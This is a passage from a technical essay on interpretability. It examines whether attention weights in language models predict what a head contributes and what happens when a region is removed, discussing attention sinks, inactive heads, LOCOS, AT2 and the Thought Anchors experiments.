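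They also shrank the first token's value vector in the layers with sinks and found that the model's predictions got steadily worse. This is good evidence that the vector matters but weaker evidence for suppression, because the later layers might do worse with any unfamiliar input. Removing only the part of the vector that opposes the other tokens would be a better test of suppression.

The two views can be reconciled, because a sink can matter to the model as a whole while most individual heads use it to keep their output small. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting the opening marker can badly damage a model even though many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

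The dispute matters little for measuring what a token reads, because a fixed opening marker contains no information about the prompt, however much it contributes. Later sinks may be different. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that punctuation often gathers information from the words before it, so a token that attends to a full stop can be reading the sentence.

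### Heads that add almost nothing

A head can also be idle without attending to the first token, for example by spreading its attention over several tokens with short vectors. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding such heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

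On average, 12.18% of the heads could be removed with accuracy staying within 1% of the original, but only 4.61% could be removed when heads were selected by their attention to the first token. The best criterion in most models was a small output norm relative to the other heads in the layer. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, it identified 19.54% of the heads, compared with 1.46% for first-token attention.

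The average of 12.18% is probably a little high, because it uses the best of eleven alternatives for each model, chosen on the same benchmark. In three models, first-token attention did slightly better than all eleven. Heads that are useless for a multiple-choice question may matter in a long conversation. Still, the gap in the OLMo-2 models is too large and consistent to dismiss.

An average that counts every head equally includes these inactive heads at full weight. Suppose 120 of a model's 1,000 heads are inactive and have a lift of 5 on the returns policy, while the other 880 have a lift of 0.5. The average lift is 1.04, which suggests that the policy gets about as much attention as it would under uniform attention, but the heads that write something give it only half that much. If the inactive heads mostly attend to a sink instead, the average can be lower than the lift among the active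 heads.

Different heads are inactive on different inputs, so researchers can't fix this by dropping the same heads from every prompt. They can weight each head's lift by its output norm at the query token and report the weighted average beside the ordinary one. The norm should be measured after multiplying by the output matrix, which can lengthen or shorten a vector. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured it before that step, as did *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026).

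But the norm of a head's total output doesn't show how much of the output came from a particular region. Measuring that requires adding up only the region's vectors, as Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) did in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length, with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". They swapped representations between prompts and found that the model stored the length at the token "-word" and last used it there at layer 18.

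They then measured the norm of what every head in that layer carried from "-word" to each token of the sentence. Only three heads had norms noticeably above zero. One contributed most early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. Measuring at a single query token could easily have missed two of them.

### Choosing heads by what they write

A large contribution can be unrelated to the answer. Logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS) counts only the part of a contribution that raises the answer's logit. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) introduced it in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* to find heads that retrieve information without copying words.

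A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final representation, after some rescaling, and a vector that belongs to that token. If u is the answer's vector, a head's direct contribution to the answer's logit from prefix token j is:

φⱼ = aⱼ (zⱼ · u)

In an illustration from the paper, the answer is the name "Yuki" and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One gives it an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", while the other gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". Choosing heads by attention weight would pick the first, but LOCOS picks the second.

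To score a head, Gema and colleagues add up φ over the region that contains the relevant fact, then subtract what a stretch of the same length elsewhere contributes on average:

score = φ(R) − [|R| / (n − |R|)] × φ(rest)

In their worked example, a 12-token fact in a 3,000-token prompt contributes 4.7 and everything else contributes 58.3. On average, 12 tokens from the rest of the prompt contribute 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. The fact supplies only 7.5% of the head's total contribution to the answer, but that is nearly 19 times its 0.4% share of the tokens.

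Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on questions whose answers depend on the meaning of a sentence hidden in a long text. They disabled the heads it chose by replacing their query vectors with an average one, so that where the heads attended no longer depended on the question. Disabling 50 of these heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the strongest rival method reduced it to 0.292.

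That rival looks for heads whose most attended token is the very word the model writes next, so it is poorly suited to a test without copying. A fairer comparison keeps the LOCOS formula but puts the attention weight aⱼ in place of φⱼ. The score then becomes:

(mass − token share) / (1 − token share)

This measure is positive exactly when the lift is above 1. Within one prompt, it ranks heads in the same order as mass or lift, so the comparison directly tests choosing heads by attention against choosing them by contribution.

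| Model | Heads disabled | Score with LOCOS heads disabled | Score with attention-ranked heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Lower scores mean the method found heads the model needed more. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the attention measure on Qwen3-8B disappears when the attention measure stops looking for copied words. LOCOS also did better on Gemma-3-12B, the two methods were about equal on two other models, and attention did better on Gemma-3-27B. Across these six models, contribution is the safer guide, but attention mass was still useful.

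One possible objection is that removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it. Gema and colleagues respond by disabling the heads with the most negative scores, which hardly affected retrieval. They describe these as heads that support the answer from text outside the relevant sentence. But the formula shrinks outside contributions so much that, in the 3,000-token example, they would have to total 249 to produce a score of −1. Many strongly negative heads may instead be using text within the sentence to lower the answer's logit, and disabling those wouldn't be expected to hurt retrieval.

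Better evidence comes from other tasks. Disabling the LOCOS heads left performance on simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near normal, but it cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs.

LOCOS also misses contributions that later layers have to transform before they favour the answer. In the Qwen3 models, its top heads were mostly in the last quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues also tested heads by copying one head's output at a time from an intact prompt into a prompt with the fact removed or scrambled. Only two of the ten most effective heads in Qwen3-8B were also in the LOCOS top ten.

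### When lift and contribution rank regions alike

Contribution lift equals lift multiplied by the region's contribution per unit of attention. Two regions rank in the same order under both measures if they contribute similar positive amounts per unit, or if their lifts differ by more than their contributions per unit do. Region A's lift is six times B's, but when their vectors point the same way, B contributes twenty times as much per unit of attention, so A ranks higher by lift and B ranks higher by contribution lift.

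The rankings are most likely to agree when the passages contain similar text, sinks are removed, and the head uses the passages in the same way. In BERT, the norms typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. If two documents have lifts of 1.5 and 0.5, differences in norm of that size can't reverse their order, but differences in direction could. The rankings are also more likely to agree when a head copies text literally, because it usually promotes the word it attends to.

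Attention lift and contribution lift are most likely to disagree when one region contains a sink. For example, using the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, a 200-token system prompt that includes the first token of a 2,000-token prefix would have an attention lift of about 7.4, or 25 times that of an average region elsewhere. Its contribution lift would be about 2.3, less than three times the average region's. The difference disappears if the first token is excluded.

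The two measures can also disagree when a region's vectors oppose the rest of the output, or when the average over heads includes many that write almost nothing. If the policy has a high lift but a contribution near zero, the heads attended to it but added little from it to the query token. Heads that give it a large contribution despite a low lift are candidates for ablation.

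## Does attention to a region predict what happens when the region is removed?

Contribution weights, like attention weights, describe what a token takes directly from its prefix. But a region can also affect the answer through the tokens in between, and a measurement at the last token misses this. Attention to the returns policy is at best a prediction of how the model would have answered without it, and a researcher has to check that prediction with an experiment.

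### How a region reaches the answer through other tokens

Suppose the shop's customer asks how long they have to return a lamp. Information about the time limit in the policy can then reach the answer in steps:

1. In an early layer, the word "return" in the question attends to the policy's sentence about a thirty-day limit. The head adds information about the limit to the representation of "return".
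2. In a later layer, the last token of the prompt attends to "return". The head computes that word's value vector from its updated representation, so it passes on the limit along with the word.
3. The model predicts "thirty" from the last token's representation.

Suppose the question's tokens put 40% of their attention on the policy in the early layer. In the later layer, the last token puts 30% of its attention on the question and only 1% on the policy. Multiplying the weights along each path gives a rough idea of its strength, which is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 through the question and 0.01 directly. If the policy has 20% of the tokens, its lift at the last token is 0.05, even though the indirect path is twelve times as strong. (The multiplication treats all vectors as equally informative, so it's only a rough guide.)

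This route needs tokens between the region and the query token. If the shop put the policy after the question, the causal mask would prevent the question from attending to it, and the last token would probably have to read more of the policy directly. The order of the prompt can therefore change the lift at the last token even if the policy matters just as much.

When a model reasons in writing, later tokens can also get information from the prefix indirectly. Once the model has written "the policy allows thirty days", they can attend to those words instead of the policy.

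### Deleting the region or blocking attention to it

Three experiments cut different routes. The table assumes that the model has written its reasoning before it answers.

| Experiment | What can still carry the policy's content to the answer |
|---|---|
| Block the last token's attention to the policy | The question's tokens and the reasoning |
| Block every later token's attention to the policy, but keep the text | The words of the reasoning |
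| Delete the policy and let the model write everything again | Nothing, unless the content appears elsewhere |

The first experiment tests whether the last token needs to read the policy directly. The answer may depend on the policy even if the effect is small, because the question's tokens may already contain what the model needs. A large effect can also mislead, as the clinical-coding study's results suggest, because blocking a region increases the weights on all other tokens.

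The second experiment also cuts the route through the question's tokens, but it can still have little effect if the reasoning already states the time limit. It puts the model in an unnatural situation, in which the text discusses a policy that no later token can attend to.

Deleting the policy tests its total effect, but it changes more than the policy's content. It shortens the prefix, and if the region includes the first token, another token may become the attention sink. The model might also reply that it can't see a policy, which would lower the probability of "thirty days" whatever the policy had said. Replacing the policy with one that allows sixty days avoids this problem, and if the answer changes to "sixty", the model used the content.

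Deleting the policy can also leave the answer unchanged even when the model used it. For example, the model might have guessed thirty days anyway, or the system prompt might repeat the limit. In the second case, deleting either passage alone may change nothing, while deleting both changes the answer.

The first and third experiments are easier to interpret together. If deletion changes the answer but blocking at the last token doesn't, the information probably reached the last token indirectly. If only blocking changes the answer, the redistributed attention probably caused the change, since the model gives the same answer when the policy is deleted.

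### Learning how much each head should count

Researchers argued in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. They could also often change the weights substantially with little effect on the output, and argued that the original weights therefore couldn't be the explanation for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention together with its other parts, so it may never produce the weights that a researcher imposes on one example at a time. They added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. The dispute mainly concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so it left open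 how well attention in a transformer's many heads predicts the effect of removing text.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, approached this as a prediction problem. They divide a prompt's context into sources, which can be sentences or single tokens, and give each source s a score:

score(s) = θ₁ × mass₁(s) + θ₂ × mass₂(s) + … + θₖ × massₖ(s)

Here k is the number of heads, and massₕ(s) is the attention mass that head h puts on the source, averaged over the query tokens of the response. The coefficient θₕ determines how much head h counts toward the score. If all the coefficients are equal, the score ranks sources by their average attention mass over heads.

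Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns the coefficients from removals. For each of 2,000 training examples, they made 32 random versions of the context, giving each source an even chance of being left out. They left a source out by blocking attention to it in every layer and head, and they recorded the probability of the original response for each version. They started with equal coefficients and adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining sources and the log-odds of the response.

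Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once. The main alternative fits separate scores for every response, which takes at least 32 runs per response. AT2 therefore needs fewer total runs after about 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run to handle a new response.

### How well the scores predict removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. The top-5 drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and it shows whether a method finds the most important sources. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the other sources too. To compute it, they removed random sets of sources, added up the scores of those that remained, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the probability of the response.

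The next table shows an invented example with three sentences. Method 1 gives sentences A, B and C scores of 5, 3 and 1, and method 2 gives them 1, 3 and 5.

| Sentences kept | Probability of the response | Total score, method 1 | Total score, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 8 | 4 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

Method 1 puts the four versions in the right order, so its LDS is 1. Method 2 has an LDS of −0.4.

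On real prompts, fitting separate scores for each response can get close to the maximum LDS. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested *ContextCite* (2024), the version of this approach that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for comparison. On two question-answering datasets, ContextCite's LDS was 0.83 and 0.89 for Llama 3 8B, and 0.84 and 0.94 for Qwen 3 8B. TokenShapley, another method, scored between 0.14 and 0.58.

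AT2 performed about as well as this approach did with many removals per response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of summaries and questions, and on a reasoning model with two more, using 400 examples from each dataset. AT2 consistently beat the plain average over heads, which did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

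Averaging attention over heads can hide a head that attends to the relevant text. When Phi-3.5-mini listed a kicker's field goals from a report of an American football game as 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended to unrelated parts of the text. In the average over all heads, the highest score went to a token with no apparent connection to the answer.

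Both tests reward a method for predicting the effects of removals, which is what AT2 learns to do. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* warns that the two measures tend to favour methods based on leaving text out, and its own measure ranked the methods differently, especially on Qwen models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a more practical test, using the scores to choose which passages to keep in prompts from HotpotQA, where each question depends on two passages among many distractors. Across 4,000 questions, answers improved more with the passages AT2 chose than with those chosen by the plain average or the approach with 32 removals. For this test, AT2 had learned its coefficients from other HotpotQA questions.

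### What AT2 implies for an unweighted lift

When every source is a single token, all sources have the same token share, so all-head lift and average mass rank them in the same order. The poor results of average mass with single tokens therefore apply to lift too.

Dividing attention mass by sentence length changes how sentences rank, but it isn't clear that this improves the prediction. A long sentence gets more mass partly because it has more tokens, but removing it also takes away more information. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for tracing an output to malicious or false passages in the context, used average attention per token as a baseline. This baseline, which equals lift divided by a constant within one prompt, performed worse than the paper's own method.

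Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that in the earlier tests in *ContextCite*, the plain average came close to the removal-based scores for some models but was very inaccurate for others. An unweighted lift may therefore rank regions well in one model and badly in another, and the lift alone doesn't show which case applies. A researcher can check by removing regions from a sample of prompts and comparing the effects with the lifts.

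AT2's coefficients could also be used to weight the lift:

weighted lift = (θ₁ × lift₁ + … + θₖ × liftₖ) / (θ₁ + … + θₖ)

The lift weighted by AT2's coefficients equals 1 under uniform attention, like the ordinary lift. But AT2 allows negative coefficients, so the weighted lift isn't necessarily an average of the heads' lifts. It can be negative, or very large if the coefficients nearly cancel. AT2's own score is better for predicting the effect of removing a region, while the unweighted lift is easier to interpret as a description of attention.

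A high coefficient doesn't show that a head carries information to the answer. If a head attends to the right sentence but writes almost nothing, its attention can still help predict the effect of removing that sentence.

AT2 also uses only attention from the response to the context, so it doesn't track influence that passes through other tokens. Its success suggests that some heads usually attend directly to the sources that matter in these tasks, even if part of those sources' effect is indirect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses interactions between tokens.

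Attention to a region can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing it, because the region may support a word the model didn't choose. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, then writes "cat". It probably attended to text relevant to both words, but removing the text that supports "dog" could make "cat" more likely.

### Letters that count equally but get unequal attention

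Attention at the last token can stay much the same while the text's influence on the answer changes. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The main version used 40 letters in random order, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. After the last letter, the model answered the same conversation in two ways, directly and after reasoning in writing.

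To measure each letter's influence, Xue and colleagues fitted this formula to the answers from up to 200 sequences per model:

preference = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. Each xᵢ is 1 if the letter at position i is one target and −1 if it is the other, so changing that letter to the other target changes the predicted preference by 2wᵢ. The weights therefore estimate the effect of replacing a letter, regardless of how its information reaches the output. If the model counts correctly, every position has the same weight.

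Direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters and slightly on the first ones. Averaged over seven models, the probability of the right answer was about chance. When the models reasoned first, they did better, and the weights became nearly uniform.

Xue and colleagues measured attention in five layers of each of four models, at the token from which the model predicts its answer. To keep the selection of heads separate from the measurement, they split the conversations into two halves. In each half, they ranked the heads by their attention to the letters when the model reasoned, and kept the smallest set that provided at least 90% of that attention. They then measured those heads in the other half, using the same heads for both kinds of answer.

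This avoids the winner's curse, and using the same heads for direct and reasoned answers makes the comparison fair. In both cases, attention to the letters was concentrated at the two ends of the sequence. Xue and colleagues rescaled the attention to sum to one over the 40 letters, so equal attention would give each letter 2.5%. Their curves show how the heads divided their attention among the letters, but not how much of their total attention the letters received.

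Attention seemed to predict influence quite well for direct answers, but not for reasoned answers. In direct answers, both were highest at the ends. In reasoned answers, the last token hardly attended to the letters in the middle, even though they mattered about as much as the others.

The model's written reasoning probably explains the difference. In a 20-letter example from Gemma-4-E2B-it, attention during the reasoning moved through the letters in order as the model counted, then again as it checked the count. Part of the final token's attention went to the written counts and conclusions. Xue and colleagues chose their examples for illustration, but report that most of the other trials they inspected looked similar.

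The evidence for this route is still descriptive, because Xue and colleagues didn't change the written counts or block attention to them. They propose both as future tests. They also can't rule out that the model had already formed a count while reading the letters, and that reasoning only helped it use that count. In that case, strong attention to the last letter could have been a way of reading the whole sequence, because that letter's representation might contain the running total.

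The choice of heads also limits the result. Heads that specialise in reading the written counts may attend little to the original letters, so the selection could have excluded them and made the measured attention to the counts too low.

Another experiment shows why token share matters. Models played ten counting games of 20 letters in one conversation, answering directly each time. Averaged over all heads in the recorded layers, attention to the current game's letters fell from 4.45% in the first three games to 3.79% in the last three. Xue and colleagues conclude that the models gave less attention to the current evidence. But the conversation also got much longer. If every game added about the same number of tokens, the letters' token share fell by roughly three quarters or more, so their lift rose to around four times what it had been. Even so, the models gave the right answer less probability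 in the later games.

### Comparing three measures on the same reasoning

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with two kinds of experiment on long written reasoning. The study used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

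Bogdan and colleagues' first method, resampling, measures a sentence's total effect. The model writes the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before the sentence, where the model can write a different one. They keep only the replacements that differ enough in meaning from the original, then compare the final answers from the two sets. They also measure how much the original sentence changes the chance that a particular later sentence, or one like it, appears.

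The second method uses attention alone. For each head, it averages the attention per token that each sentence receives from text at least four sentences later. Some heads, called receiver heads, concentrate this attention on a few sentences. The method identifies them by the kurtosis of each head's values, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. Heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so the same heads tended to stand out on different problems.

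The third method, attention suppression, blocks all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every layer and head, and measures how much the model's predictions for the existing text change. This measurement leaves out effects that depend on the model writing different text, but it can include indirect effects between sentences, although Bogdan and colleagues say that it isolates direct ones. For example, if suppressing sentence 10 changes the representations in sentence 15, and sentence 20 attends to sentence 15, the measured effect on sentence 20 includes that indirect route.

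| Comparison with resampling | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention suppression, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention suppression, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Suppression and resampling agree, but weakly. Their correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, but a rank correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations with suppression substantial, given that the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Noise probably does lower the correlations, since some sentences had fewer than ten replacements left after the filter for meaning. Correlating the results from two halves of the resampled solutions would show how much agreement the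 noise allows.

A sentence's position in the solution may also explain some of the agreement between attention and resampling, since Bogdan and colleagues say that position confounds their receiver-head results. Attention from these heads is therefore a weak guide to which sentences matter, even though the heads were chosen because they attend selectively.

Making the model answer immediately after a sentence can fail to show that sentence's effect. In one problem, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It is first on course to answer 20, but in sentence 13 it starts to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows that this sentence greatly improves the chance of a correct answer. Forcing an answer straight after the sentence doesn't show the improvement, because the model hasn't done the calculation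 yet.

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether receiver heads matter for accuracy. They ablated those with the highest kurtosis and compared the results with those from ablating the same number of other heads in each layer. The model attempted 32 problems, 16 times each, and solved 64.1% with no heads ablated.

| Heads ablated, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
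|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. When 512 were ablated, the drop was nearly ten percentage points larger for receiver heads than for control heads, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.02). But 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads, and removing that many control heads also caused a 27-point drop. The receiver heads are therefore somewhat more important than other heads in the same layers, but the reading isn't concentrated in a few heads.

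The comparison is also harder to interpret at that size. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were receiver heads, which left too few others to serve as controls. Bogdan and colleagues instead used the heads with the lowest kurtosis in those layers, some of which were also in the receiver group. This overlap would tend to reduce the gap, while choosing the least selective heads could increase it.

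The ablation also doesn't show whether accuracy falls because receiver heads can no longer attend to the sentences they favour. Blocking only that attention would test this.
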